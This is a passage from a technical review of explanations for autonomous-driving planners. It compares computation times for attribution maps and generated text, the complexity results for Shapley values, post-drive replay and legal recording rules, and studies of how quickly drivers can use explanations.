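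These times would be longer in a car. The network was VGG16, an image classifier from 2014 with about 138 million parameters, which takes one small picture as input. Alpamayo 1 has about 70 times as many parameters and takes sixteen pictures. Zhang and McMillan's timing also made the methods look faster, because they ran the largest batches that fitted into memory and reported the average time per image. If a batch of sixteen images takes about 25 seconds, each image counts as 1.58 seconds, but no map is ready until the whole batch is done. A car has only one current scene to explain, so it cannot divide the time across a batch.

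The component times in *Alpamayo-R1* allow a rough estimate of how long explanations would take for a driving VLA. Without text, one run from images to trajectory takes 29 milliseconds on an RTX 6000 Pro Blackwell, a much faster workstation card. A backward pass usually takes about twice as long as a forward pass, so a plain gradient would need roughly 90 milliseconds. A second card of the same speed could then just about compute a gradient for every plan. Integrated Gradients would take 1.8 seconds with 20 points and 27 seconds with 300. The 2,560 reruns that occlusion needs for Alpamayo 1 would take 74 seconds, even at 29 milliseconds each.

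Running many masked copies of the input at once would not save much time, because a single set of camera images already keeps the graphics processor busy. When Jeon and colleagues gave Alpamayo 1 six copies of its input together, the vision encoder took 5.6 times as long as for one copy, and the language decoder's first pass over the input took 5.3 times as long.

### Why text takes longer with every word

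A language decoder can process its whole input in parallel, but it has to generate text one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the computer runs all of the decoder's layers again. It reuses the intermediate results for earlier tokens, but it still has to read all of the decoder's parameters from memory. Each token therefore takes about the same time, so the total time grows in proportion to the length of the text.

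Jeon and colleagues found that Alpamayo 1 generated 10.12 tokens a second on a DGX Spark, a compact desktop computer from NVIDIA. At that speed, a single token, often no more than a short word, took up an entire 100-millisecond planning cycle. The texts were usually 11 to 20 tokens long and took 1.1 to 2.0 seconds to generate. The software allows up to 256 tokens, which would take 25 seconds. The researchers never saw a text longer than 20 tokens, but they kept the limit at 256 because a lower one might harm the model's reasoning. An engineer who has to guarantee a deadline would still need to lower it.

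Producing one trajectory took about 4 seconds, including a quarter of a second to prepare the input before any network ran and about 0.65 seconds for the action decoder. Alpamayo 1 can also generate several candidate trajectories, with a separate text for each. With six candidates, the total rose to 13.33 seconds. Jeon and colleagues cut this to 4.10 seconds by using one text for all six and making the action decoder more efficient, with little effect on driving quality. But because all six trajectories now share one text, it cannot explain why the car follows one rather than another.

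*Alpamayo-R1* reports only 99 milliseconds for text and trajectory together on the RTX 6000 Pro Blackwell. Encoding the images takes 3.4 milliseconds, the first pass over the input takes 16.5, generating 40 tokens of text takes 70, and generating the trajectory takes 8.8. The model meets the deadline mainly because its action decoder produces all the trajectory points together, here in five rounds, so the model doesn't have to write them as tokens. Writing the trajectory that way would require 127 more tokens and take 222 milliseconds, for a total of 312.

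The text now accounts for 70% of the time. At 1.75 milliseconds per token, a 41st token would push the total past 100 milliseconds. NVIDIA's researchers accept the extra time partly because the model drove better when trained with text. In challenging scenes, the best of six predicted trajectories was off by 0.87 metres on average, compared with 0.99 metres for a version trained without text. This comparison doesn't show whether the content of the text caused the improvement.

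The paper does not give the size of the model that took 99 milliseconds, but the speed suggests that it was small. Some of the paper's experiments use a version with half a billion parameters, a twentieth of the size of the released Alpamayo 1. The graphics card can read about 1.8 terabytes a second from memory, or about 3 gigabytes in 1.75 milliseconds, which is enough for some 1.6 billion parameters at the usual two bytes each. A much larger model could reach this speed only if the engineers had compressed it heavily or generated several tokens per pass. The gap between 99 milliseconds and 4 seconds is therefore probably due to the size of the model as well as to the computer.

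### From the laboratory to the van

Huang and colleagues timed Alpamayo-1.5, an update of Alpamayo 1 with the same number of parameters, on one RTX A6000 in the laboratory and another in the van. They used the same settings and the same 200 test inputs on both. The median time was 959 milliseconds in the laboratory and 1,337 in the van, even with no other program using the graphics card.

They then started the van's usual software, including the cameras, localisation, logging and three display tools, without letting the model control the van. The median rose to 4,531 milliseconds, and the 95th percentile was 7,490. After they closed the display tools and the software that published the added camera's images, the median fell to 2,014 milliseconds. They used this setup for actual driving, and Alpamayo-1.5 missed the 1.2-second deadline on every run.

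The display tools and camera image compression had been taking up most of the main processor's time. Profiling by Jeon and colleagues suggests why this slows down a model that runs on the graphics card. The main processor has to start each of the model's many small operations, and the card sits idle until the next one arrives. Showing passengers a heat map or a line of text also requires display software, which could delay driving decisions if it runs on the planner's computer.

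Text also makes the timing less predictable. With no other program on the van's card, DriveVA took a median of 947 milliseconds, with a 95th percentile of 949. Alpamayo-1.5, whose text varies in length with the scene, took a median of 1,337 milliseconds, with a 95th percentile of 2,289. Newer models may not fit in the card's memory. Alpamayo 2 Super needs 70 gibibytes, and the card has 48 gigabytes.

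### Explanations from a separate model

Jeon and colleagues point out that a slow language model can still be useful alongside a fast planner. Gariboldi, Tokida and colleagues (2025) built such a system in *VLAD*. A language model takes the camera images as input, chooses a high-level command such as "turn left" and generates an explanation for it. A separate driving network turns the command and the images into a trajectory.

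Short explanations, which only justify the command, took 0.88 seconds, while long ones, which also describe the scene and the road users to watch, took 3.4 seconds. Compressing the model's parameters to four bits each saved less than a tenth of a second in either case. The paper does not name the computer used for these measurements.

Gariboldi and colleagues concede that 3 seconds is too slow for real-time use, but argue that 0.8 seconds is enough because people cannot take in explanations any faster. This is a good reason not to produce ten explanations a second, but it does not make a late explanation more useful. At 30 metres per second, the car travels 26 metres before the short explanation is complete and 102 metres before the long one is. The explanations also give reasons only for the command. If the car turns left too fast, the cause may be in the driving network, which the explanations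 do not cover.

*KLDrive* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) went further and separated explanation from driving altogether, by answering questions about recorded scenes. The system combines camera and laser data into a graph of the objects around the car. A language model then answers by calling fixed operations on the graph, such as selecting all pedestrians or counting the cars in front of one of them, and an engineer can check every step.

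On an RTX A6000, the system took 1.26 seconds on average to answer a question. Questions about whether an object was present took 0.71 seconds, and answers in full sentences took 2.95 seconds. On a Jetson Orin NX, a small computer for robots and vehicles, the average was 57 seconds. Tian and colleagues designed the system for offline analysis, where a minute per question is acceptable. For the car that braked on an open road, the engineer could use the system to check whether the sensor data contained an obstacle, but not whether the planner had reacted to it.

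### Comparing the times

| What the time covers | Computer | Time | Distance at 30 m/s | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text and trajectory, model size not stated | RTX 6000 Pro Blackwell | 0.099 s | 3 m | *Alpamayo-R1* |
| Text and trajectory, Alpamayo 1 | DGX Spark | about 4 s | 120 m | Jeon and colleagues |
| Text and trajectory, Alpamayo-1.5 | RTX A6000, laboratory | 0.96 s | 29 m | Huang and colleagues |
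| The same, no other program on the card | RTX A6000, van | 1.34 s | 40 m | Huang and colleagues |
| The same, with all the van's usual software | RTX A6000, van | 4.53 s | 136 m | Huang and colleagues |
| Short explanation of a command | not stated | 0.88 s | 26 m | Gariboldi and colleagues |
| Long explanation of a command | not stated | 3.41 s | 102 m | Gariboldi and colleagues |
| Answer to a question about a scene | RTX A6000 | 1.26 s | 38 m | Tian and colleagues |
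| The same | Jetson Orin NX | 57 s | 1.7 km | Tian and colleagues |
| Attribution map, their own method | RTX 3090 | 1.58 s | 47 m | Zhang and McMillan |
| Attribution map, RISE | RTX 3090 | 6.34 s | 190 m | Zhang and McMillan |
| Attribution map, Extremal Perturbation | RTX 3090 | 33.50 s | 1 km | Zhang and McMillan |

The times in the table are not a reliable way to rank the methods by speed. The question-answering system was 45 times slower on a different computer, and Alpamayo-1.5 became almost five times slower on the same type of graphics card. Differences of that size between two rows may therefore have nothing to do with the method. For instance, the table is not evidence that a short explanation of a command takes less time to produce than an answer about a scene.

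The times also cover different work. The times for the Alpamayo models include generating the trajectory, so part of that time would be needed even without an explanation. The times for attribution maps exclude the prediction that the map explains, so in a car they would be added to the planner's own time. The figures for Alpamayo-1.5 are medians, and the others are mostly averages or single values that don't show how slow the worst cases were.

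To find out whether an explanation is fast enough for a particular car, an engineer would have to time it on that car's computer while the planner is running, from the camera image to the finished explanation, and look at the slowest cases. The attribution times in the table come from very different conditions, because Zhang and McMillan could fill the graphics card's memory with their own batches, whereas in a car the planner needs much of that memory.

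## Can explanations be computed faster, or left until after the drive?

Attribution methods are slow mainly because they rerun the driving network on many altered inputs. To reduce the number of runs, engineers can look for a shortcut that gives the exact result, accept an estimate, or train a second network to predict the result. They can also record the inputs and compute the explanations after the drive.

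### The price of an exact answer

Computing exact Shapley values for n features requires running the network once for each of the 2ⁿ subsets. At 29 milliseconds per run, the time given in *Alpamayo-R1* for running without text, a scene with 20 objects as features would take 8.4 hours. With 30 objects it would take almost a year, and with 40 about a thousand years.

For a linear model, software can compute the exact values in one step by multiplying each feature's weight by the feature's difference from the baseline. Complexity theorists study whether such shortcuts exist for every model of a given kind. They call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would also quickly solve a large family of famously hard problems, such as deciding whether any combination of true and false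 values satisfies a logical formula. The results below assume, as most computer scientists do, that NP-hard problems have no fast method.

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied explanations that come with a guarantee, which heat maps do not. A sufficient reason is a set of features whose values determine the output, whatever values the other features take. Suppose a car brakes if there are brake lights ahead or the gap is closing. In a scene with both, either one alone is a sufficient reason.

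To confirm that three yes-or-no features out of 20 are a sufficient reason, a program has to rule out an exception among the 2¹⁷ (about 131,000) combinations of the others. Barceló and colleagues proved that for neural networks this check is as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution. Finding the smallest sufficient reason also requires a search over candidate sets, which puts the problem in a class, Σ₂ᵖ, that researchers believe is harder still. An engineer could settle for a sufficient reason from which no feature can be dropped, even if a smaller one exists. Finding one by trying to drop each of the 20 features in turn takes only 20 checks, but each check is still hard.

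The difficulty arises because networks can compute logical formulas. With inputs of 0 or 1, a unit that computes ReLU(1 − x) gives "not x", and one that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) gives "x₁ and x₂". Units like these can be combined to compute any logical formula, and the resulting network is not much larger than the formula. A fast method for explaining every network would therefore solve the logical puzzles too.

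Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) found in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* that when features are independent, computing SHAP values is exactly as hard as computing the model's average output. The values add up to the difference between the actual output and the average, so subtracting their sum from the actual output gives the average. Conversely, the researchers recovered the values from averages taken under several different feature probabilities by solving a system of linear equations. Averages are easy to compute for linear regression and decision trees. For networks with sigmoid units, whose output follows a smooth S-shaped curve, the problem is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, which researchers believe is harder than finding one.

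Simplifying the question has mostly not made explanations easier to compute. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) proves that SHAP stays hard for several kinds of network even when a single fixed baseline replaces the average over many inputs. Counterfactuals are also hard to compute. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) scores each counterfactual by how far the output remains from the requested one and how much the input has to change. It proves that, for networks with one hidden layer and yes-or-no inputs, no fast method can guarantee a score even within an exponentially large factor of the best.

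Simplifying the network helps only if the restriction is severe. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) shows that for networks whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1, computing exact SHAP values becomes tractable if the width of the layers is limited, but limiting the number of layers is not enough. Driving VLAs have thousands of units per layer, so they are far from that case. Another restricted design adds up the outputs of small networks that each take one feature as input. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) shows that if a few features can interact within each small network, finding the smallest sufficient reason becomes as hard as for networks in general.

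### What hardness means for one network

These theorems describe how the worst-case time grows with size across all networks of a kind. They rule out a method that is fast on every such network. A particular driving network might still be regular enough for a program to explain it quickly, but an engineer cannot determine from the theorems whether it is.

*Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) computed exact Shapley values for a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The image was divided into 64 superpixels, which have more than 10¹⁹ subsets, and the program finished in 34 seconds. The program takes a group of subsets, such as all those that include a certain superpixel, and calculates lower and upper limits on the network's output across the group. If the limits coincide, it does not need to check the subsets individually. Otherwise it splits the group and tries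 again. On this network, the output was constant across many large groups.

The number of features was a poor predictor of difficulty. The program narrowed the values to within 10% of the network's output in 13 seconds on one dataset with 60 features, but never got that close on three others with fewer features. All these networks are tiny compared with a driving model, and 34 seconds is 340 planning cycles.

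Even when explanations are hard to compute, Artelt and colleagues point out that imperfect counterfactuals often help people, and they call for research on average cases rather than worst cases. Most of the theorems also assume discrete inputs, so they apply well to questions about which objects are present. Artelt and colleagues consider continuous inputs largely unexplored.

### Estimating from a sample

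To estimate Shapley values, software can average over a random sample of the orders in which the features join, instead of all of them. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) gives a bound on the error this leaves. With M random orders, n features and a largest possible change of B from any one feature, all the estimates are, with probability at least 1 − δ, within

B × √(2 ln(2n/δ) / M)

of the true values. For 20 objects and a braking score between 0 and 1, B is 1. To be 95% sure that every estimate is within 0.1, an engineer needs 1,337 orders. That takes about 25,000 runs of the network, or 12 minutes at 29 milliseconds each. Halving the permitted error to 0.05 raises the time to 49 minutes. The usual error is smaller than the bound, but an engineer who wants a guarantee has to plan for the bound.

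Better estimators produce more accurate Shapley values from the same number of runs. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, fit a simpler model, such as a set of decision trees, to the sampled outputs. They compute the simpler model's Shapley values quickly and exactly, then use the samples to correct the remaining difference. In their experiments, the error was up to 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's. With very few samples, though, the version with decision trees did worse than KernelSHAP. Their smallest samples had ten runs per feature, which would take 5.8 seconds for 20 objects.

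Boetius and colleagues add that a single run of an estimator such as KernelSHAP doesn't show how large its error is, so the user has to repeat it to see how much the results vary. On one dataset, 100 repetitions of KernelSHAP with the largest samples that fitted into memory took 346 seconds, while their own program computed the exact values in 25 seconds.

### Training a network to explain another

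A learned explainer shifts computation from the drive to training. In *FastSHAP*, Jethani, Sudarshan and Covert (2021) trained a second network to estimate Shapley values in a single forward pass. They covered random parts of each input and adjusted the explainer until the scores of the visible parts added up, as nearly as possible, to the change in the model's output. This method did not require correct Shapley values as training examples. The trained explainer was orders of magnitude faster than methods that start afresh for every input.

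Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, trained an explainer on the output of existing methods. For every training input, they used these methods to compute several attribution maps, removed near-duplicates and kept the maps that scored well on ten common measures of faithfulness. The explainer learns to imitate these maps and to give higher scores to parts of the input whose removal changes the model's output more. Once trained, it needs only the input and no access to the model it explains.

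That independence makes the method convenient, but it is a serious weakness for finding faults. Suppose a driving network brakes for the shadow of one bridge but not for the almost identical shadow of the next. An explainer that receives only the images will probably produce nearly the same map for both. It has learned what usually matters to the network, but the engineer is investigating unusual behavior. If the company updates the driving network, the explainer's maps will still describe the old one until someone retrains the explainer.

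### A planner that scores its own rules

In *Learning to Explain While Planning*, Ye, Lv and colleagues (2026) built a fast explainer into a planner and gave it access to the planner's internal state. Their Rule-Aligned Diffusion Planner refines random values into a trajectory. Its input is a description of the scene, including the recent movements of nearby vehicles, the map and the route, rather than camera images. An added component, the attribution head, produces six scores with each trajectory: collision avoidance, lane keeping, speed limit compliance, physical feasibility, comfort and progress.

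Each rule i has a cost Jᵢ that rises as the trajectory breaks the rule more severely. For collisions, the cost depends on a safe distance of 0.5 + 0.8c + c²/8 metres, where c is the speed, in metres per second, at which the car is closing in on another road user. If the trajectory brings the car within 15 metres of another vehicle while closing at 10 metres per second, the safe distance is 0.5 + 8 + 12.5 = 21 metres, so the car would be 6 metres too close.

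The researchers first used these costs to adjust the planner, so that it learned to respect the rules as well as to imitate human drivers. They then froze it and trained the attribution head to reproduce scores from a slower calculation, which they call the teacher. The teacher measures how strongly each cost would respond to small changes in the finished trajectory X, which consists of D numbers:

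gᵢ = √((1/D) × Σ (∂Jᵢ/∂X)²)

Aᵢ = log(1 + gᵢ/κᵢ)

The constant κᵢ puts the six rules on a comparable scale. Computing the exact scores requires repeated backward passes through the rule formulas. The head avoids these passes by predicting all six scores directly from the planner's final internal state, the shape of the trajectory and a summary of the scene.

On stored planner states, the head took 8.18 milliseconds and the teacher 62.51, both on an RTX 4080 graphics card. In a running simulation, the planner took 251 milliseconds per step without the head and 246 with it, a difference well within the normal variation. Computing the teacher's scores during the simulation raised the time to 465 milliseconds per step. Explaining decisions with the head therefore adds almost no time, but the planner alone takes two and a half times the usual 100-millisecond planning cycle.

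The head is faster but less accurate. Ye and colleagues compared it with its teacher on three sets of simulated drives. The rank correlation between their scores, averaged over the six rules, was between 0.54 and 0.57. The same rule scored highest in both in 71 to 72% of frames. At four plans a second, the head's top rule would differ from its teacher's about once a second.

Even a perfect copy would be faithful only to what the teacher measures. The teacher calculates its scores from the scene, the finished trajectory and the rule formulas, without using anything from inside the planner. A human driver who chose the same trajectory in the same scene would get the same six scores. The head does read the planner's internal state, but its training treats any departure from the teacher's scores as an error. If a planner brakes for a vehicle that isn't there, the scores might show that the braking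 is uncomfortable or delays the journey, but not what caused it.

The scores can also understate the influence of a rule that the planner has satisfied. Suppose the car swerves around a cyclist and the finished trajectory leaves 2 metres more than the safe distance. The collision cost is then almost zero, and small changes to the trajectory hardly affect it, so collision avoidance gets a score near zero even though it may have been the whole reason for the swerve. The scores measure how sensitive each rule's cost is to small changes in the final trajectory, which can differ from how much the rule shaped that trajectory.

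Ye and colleagues tested whether high scores precede risk in the simulation. The average correlation between a rule's score and the matching risk over the next two to eight seconds was about 0.2 for both the teacher and the head, and it fell to almost zero when they shuffled the scores in time. This is modest evidence that the scores could serve as a warning, but a warning can be useful without explaining the planner. Ye and colleagues leave tests based on interventions to future work.

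### Letting the explanation arrive late

A slower method can run on a second computer while the car drives. That computer needs its own copy of the inputs, because the planner will soon overwrite them, and each explanation must be labeled with the time of the plan it explains. Otherwise, an explanation that finishes late could be shown next to a camera image taken much further down the road.

Since such a computer cannot keep up with every plan, engineers would have to choose which ones to explain. They could keep the last few seconds of inputs in memory and start the explanation when the car brakes or steers sharply. This works well for the car that brakes on an open road. But a car that fails to brake for a pedestrian may make no sharp movement, so the explanation may not start until the collision. To explain why the car didn't react, engineers need recordings from before anything seemed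 wrong.

### Replaying the decision

After the drive, engineers can load the recorded inputs into the same network, remove one object and see whether the plan changes. At 29 milliseconds per run, testing each of 20 objects and every pair of them takes about six seconds. Computing exact Shapley values takes 8.4 hours, so it can run overnight. The hardness results matter little for a scene with so few objects, because the engineers can try every combination.

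Removing a vehicle is easiest with a planner like that of Ye and colleagues, where it means deleting an entry from a list. For a network that takes camera images, someone has to edit every frame in which the vehicle appears.

The recording has to include everything that influenced the plan. For Alpamayo 1, that means the camera frames, the other inputs, and the random values from which the action decoder started. Engineers also need the exact version of the software and the network's parameters, any camera settings, and a record of which frames the planner used. At the image size given in *Alpamayo-R1*, four cameras at ten frames a second produce 15 megabytes a second without compression, or 54 gigabytes an hour. The original camera images, before the software shrinks them, would take up much more. Compression saves space, but if it discards detail, the network no longer receives quite the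 same images.

Even with a complete recording, a replay may differ from the original. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the last digits, and graphics processors don't always use the same order. The differences are usually tiny, but in a model that writes text, a tiny difference can change which word it chooses, and every later word depends on that choice. Timing can also change the result. In the test van of Huang and colleagues, other programs made the model run several times slower. If such a delay led the car to base a plan on an old image, an office computer that supplies each image promptly would not reproduce that plan.

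Engineers should therefore first replay the scene several times without changing anything. If the car's original plan does not reappear, they are studying a different decision. If the replays vary, an edit to the scene counts as evidence only if it changes the plan by more than the replays differ from each other.

A replay can also show a change in only one plan. If removing a shadow from an image means the software no longer plans to brake, the next recorded images still come from a car that braked, and the driver behind still reacts to it. To find out what would have happened over the following seconds, engineers need a simulator in which the car and everyone around it can behave differently, and the answer depends on how realistic the simulator is.

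### What the law requires

The law requires cars to record far less than a replay needs. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without constant driver supervision. It applies in the European Union and Japan, among others, but not in the United States. Cars with these systems must have a data storage system for automated driving, which logs when the lane-keeping system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. Each entry includes the date and the time to the second, and the memory must hold at least 2,500 entries.

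An investigator can use this log to establish whether the driver or the system was in control, but it contains no camera images, detected objects or planned trajectories. A separate event data recorder, under UN Regulation No. 160, stores values such as speed and braking for about five seconds before a crash. Investigators can use these values to work out how the car moved, but rerunning the decision depends on what other data the manufacturer chose to keep.

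The EU's AI Act adds little for now. It requires logging and understandable outputs from many high-risk AI systems, but Article 2 exempts systems that fall under EU vehicle approval law from nearly all of these duties. The European Commission must take the requirements into account when it writes new rules for vehicles. The Act's right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions, which Artelt and colleagues cite, applies under Article 86 to decisions in listed areas such as employment and credit. It does not entitle a passenger or a crash victim to an explanation of why a car braked.

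A recall by Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, shows how a manufacturer can establish a cause after a crash. On April 8, 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas. Zoox paused its driverless service, analysed the incident and ran tests. It concluded that the software had wrongly predicted that the other car would keep moving, when in fact it stopped. In May, Zoox recalled the software on 270 vehicles and installed an update.

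This is the company's own account, but others could in principle check the fault it describes. Engineers can compare the predicted path with the one the other car took, without first explaining the network that made the prediction. They can then give the planner the correct path and see whether it still steers into a collision. An end-to-end model may have no separate prediction to correct, so engineers would have to edit the images or the activations inside the network. To edit the activations, they would first need to know which ones represent the other car's movement.

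## Can a person in the car use an explanation in time?

Even if the car's computer finishes an explanation within a planning cycle, a person then needs several seconds to use it. A passenger in a robotaxi only has to understand the explanation, but a safety driver must also then act, as must the owner of a car that drives itself on motorways but hands back control when it cannot handle a situation.

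### How long drivers need to take over

Researchers usually measure takeover time from when the car signals the driver to take over, or the hazard appears, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button to resume control. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined results from 129 experiments involving 4,556 participants. The average was 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In the slowest condition, the car gave a 60-second countdown, so drivers had no reason to hurry.

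Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds on average to the time drivers needed to take over, compared with 0.29 seconds for reading or watching something hands-free. In a handful of studies, drivers responded 1.41 seconds sooner to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual signal, which counts against relying on a heat map on a screen to get their attention. People were also one second faster the second time they had to take over in an experiment, so a driver who unexpectedly has to take over for the first time in months may be slower than these averages suggest.

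Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) cites 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, which took just 1.14 seconds on average. Test drivers watch the road and expect trouble, which probably explains much of the difference.

Averages also don't show how long the slower drivers take. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues list, drivers in dense traffic took 3.52 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.17 seconds. If the times followed a log-normal curve, as reaction times often do, one driver in twenty needed more than 5.7 seconds. A car at 30 metres per second travels 171 metres in that time.

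Takeover time ends with the first deliberate movement, even if the driver has misjudged the situation. Experimenters often allow 7 seconds between the request and the hazard, but Liang and colleagues cite evidence that drivers still understand their surroundings poorly with that much warning. The studies they compare recommend between 5 and 15 seconds. On average, the recommended time exceeded the takeover time by 6 seconds. However, drivers may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm.

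### How long a sentence takes

Spoken English runs at roughly 150 words a minute. At that rate, "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" takes 2.8 seconds to hear, about as long as an average takeover. Most adults could read it in under 2 seconds, but they would have to look away from the road.

People also need time to understand an explanation. In *Timing Matters* (Bairy, Hajnorouzi and colleagues, 2025), 17 people played a computer game in which a single word gave the colour of coin to collect. They took 2.58 seconds on average to act on the word, and the paper suggests allowing at least 3 seconds for even the simplest explanation. This is weak evidence about driving, because players may have spent some of that time waiting for the right coin, and the average in a simpler task with arrow keys ranged from 1.2 to 3.16 seconds depending on the key.

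No one seems to have published measurements of how long a driver takes to interpret a heat map. Interpreting one is unlikely to be quicker than reading a word, since the driver has to find the bright region, match it to something on the road and work out why it mattered.

| What the person does | Average time | Distance at 30 m/s | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts to take over, real cars | 1.14 s | 34 m | Liang and colleagues |
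| Starts to take over, mostly simulators | 2.72 s | 82 m | Zhang and colleagues |
| The same, while holding a device | 3.61 s | 108 m | Zhang and colleagues |
| Acts on one word in a game | 2.58 s | 77 m | Bairy and colleagues |
| Hears a seven-word sentence | 2.8 s | 84 m | 150 words a minute |
| Takes over with the recommended margin | 8.65 s | 260 m | Liang and colleagues |

Suppose a car generates a seven-word explanation in 0.88 seconds, the time Gariboldi and colleagues reported, and the driver listens to all of it before starting to respond. If the driver then takes an average time to take over, 6.4 seconds pass in total and the car travels 192 metres, three times the distance it needs for an emergency stop. This estimate is pessimistic, because real drivers would start responding while they listened. Still, in an emergency, a tone or a vibration can start the takeover, and the explanation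 can come later.

### Before the car acts, or after

In *Look who's talking now* (2019), Du, Haspiel and colleagues tested the timing of explanations. Each of 32 people took four rides in a simulated car that needed no help from them. On one ride the car gave no explanations. On another it explained each unexpected manoeuvre 7 seconds beforehand, and on a third within a second afterwards. On the fourth it explained 7 seconds before asking for permission to act.

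Participants trusted the car most when it explained a manoeuvre before making it. But the average trust rating for the two rides with explanations, before or after the manoeuvre, was not significantly higher than for the ride without any. Anxiety and mental workload did not differ significantly between the rides. Asking for permission did not raise trust ratings either, and participants thought a car that asked was less intelligent than one that explained its plan and carried it out.

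The experiment used different events for each kind of ride, so some of the difference in trust may have come from the events themselves. The explanations given beforehand were about an oversized vehicle, heavy traffic and an approaching police car, while those given afterwards were about a parked police car, a stopped truck and a road hazard.

Seven seconds' notice is also often more than a car can give. A car can easily give it before a change of route, but Alpamayo 1 plans only 6.4 seconds ahead, and a pedestrian may step into the road with much less warning. Yet people want explanations most at such moments. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) cites studies in which people preferred explanations in risky traffic and near-crashes to a continuous commentary.

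Some researchers are trying to predict when an explanation would be welcome. Kim, Hwang and colleagues, in *TimelyTale*, collected data on real roads to do this. Rakotonirainy, Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability in Automated Driving*, propose that the car track the driver's gaze. If the car slows for a pedestrian the driver has already seen, an explanation is a distraction, but if the driver hasn't seen the pedestrian, it may be vital. The rule is sensible, but they have yet to test it, and a driver can look at a pedestrian without noticing them.

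### What to tell the driver

Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that*, compared messages about what a car was doing with messages about why. Sixty-four students, in four groups, drove a 12-kilometre course in a simulator. They steered, but the car braked by itself when a collision was imminent. One group heard "Car is braking", another heard "Obstacle ahead", a third heard both pieces of information in one sentence, and the fourth heard no message.

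Students who heard only "Car is braking" ran over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who heard the full sentence. The researchers suspect that the short message made students feel the car was in charge. The choice of message had no significant effect on the other five safety measures, which included collisions.

Students rated the car as more intelligent, helpful and reliable when they heard the reason. They felt worst with the full sentence, which was also the message that went with the safest driving, although the printed averages for how they felt run opposite to the paper's description of the scale. Timing may partly explain the discomfort. The alert started about one second before the car braked, which is long enough to say "Obstacle ahead" at an ordinary speaking rate, but the full sentence would still have been playing when the car began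 to slow.

Research with passengers seems at first to contradict these results. *Human-centric Intelligibility for Automated Vehicles* (Kim and Kim, 2025) concludes that passengers need to understand what the car is doing rather than why. *What and When to Explain* (Kim, Yeo and colleagues, 2023), an on-road study, showed passengers what the car had detected, where its network's attention lay, or both. Showing the detected objects improved passengers' ratings of trust, safety and awareness of the situation without adding to their mental burden. Kim and Kim report that such displays worked better than heat maps of attention.

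The contradiction comes mostly from how the studies label information. Koo and colleagues counted "Obstacle ahead" as a reason, but it describes what the car has detected, just as the passengers' display did. People in both studies responded well to information about the road, which they could check by looking up.

Neither result depends on the information being faithful to the planner. Kim and Kim describe their test platform as a Wizard-of-Oz system, in which a hidden person plays the part of the machine. If a person was driving, the display cannot have shown the cause of any manoeuvre, however much it helped passengers feel safe.

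### Trusting the car and predicting it

A questionnaire can easily measure how much people trust a car, but safety depends more on whether they trust it in the right situations. Suppose a car fails in five of 100 situations. One driver takes over in exactly those five, while another takes over in five chosen at random and so catches, on average, only one in 20 failures. Both drivers trust the car in 95 situations, so they might well get the same score on a questionnaire.

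To tell these drivers apart, researchers have to ask them what the car will do next and compare their answers with what it does. Experiments with CW-Net, a planner built around readable concepts, are among the few to have done this. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) reports a related finding, that well-designed explanations helped drivers assess the car's behaviour accurately in unexpected situations, and that trust rose as well. Judging an event correctly as it unfolds is useful, but it is easier than predicting the next failure.

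There is even less evidence that explanations help people intervene successfully. Du and colleagues told their participants not to take control, and the students in Koo and colleagues' experiment never had to correct a mistake by the car. *Investigating effects of multimodal explanations* did measure takeovers, by 82 drivers facing urgent situations in a simulator. Explanations that used two types of display, such as sound and text, were more effective than those that used one. But sound speeds up takeovers even when it explains nothing, so the second display may have helped only by alerting drivers better.

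Drivers' preferences are evidently a poor guide to which explanations help them. In a simulator study with 39 drivers, Wang, in *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving*, found that drivers preferred more information but that it might delay their response to hazards. In the experiment by Koo and colleagues, drivers found the fullest message the least pleasant, but it was associated with the best lane keeping.

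### When the explanation is wrong

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025) studied wrong explanations in *What Did My Car Say*. Their 232 participants watched videos of simulated rides. Each person saw nine situations, each in three versions with the same faultless driving but different explanations. When the car braked for a pedestrian, the correct explanation was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." Another version gave a cyclist as the reason. The worst version also got the action wrong, announcing that the car was merging right.

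| | Correct explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in its driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rely on it rather than take control | 37% | 24% | 16% |

People lost confidence in the driving when only the words had changed, which surprised the researchers. But it is reasonable to suspect a car's perception if it reports a cyclist where there is a pedestrian. The suspicion would be justified if the same perception system produced both the words and the driving, and much less so if the words came from a separate text generator. Passengers can't tell which kind of system produced the words.

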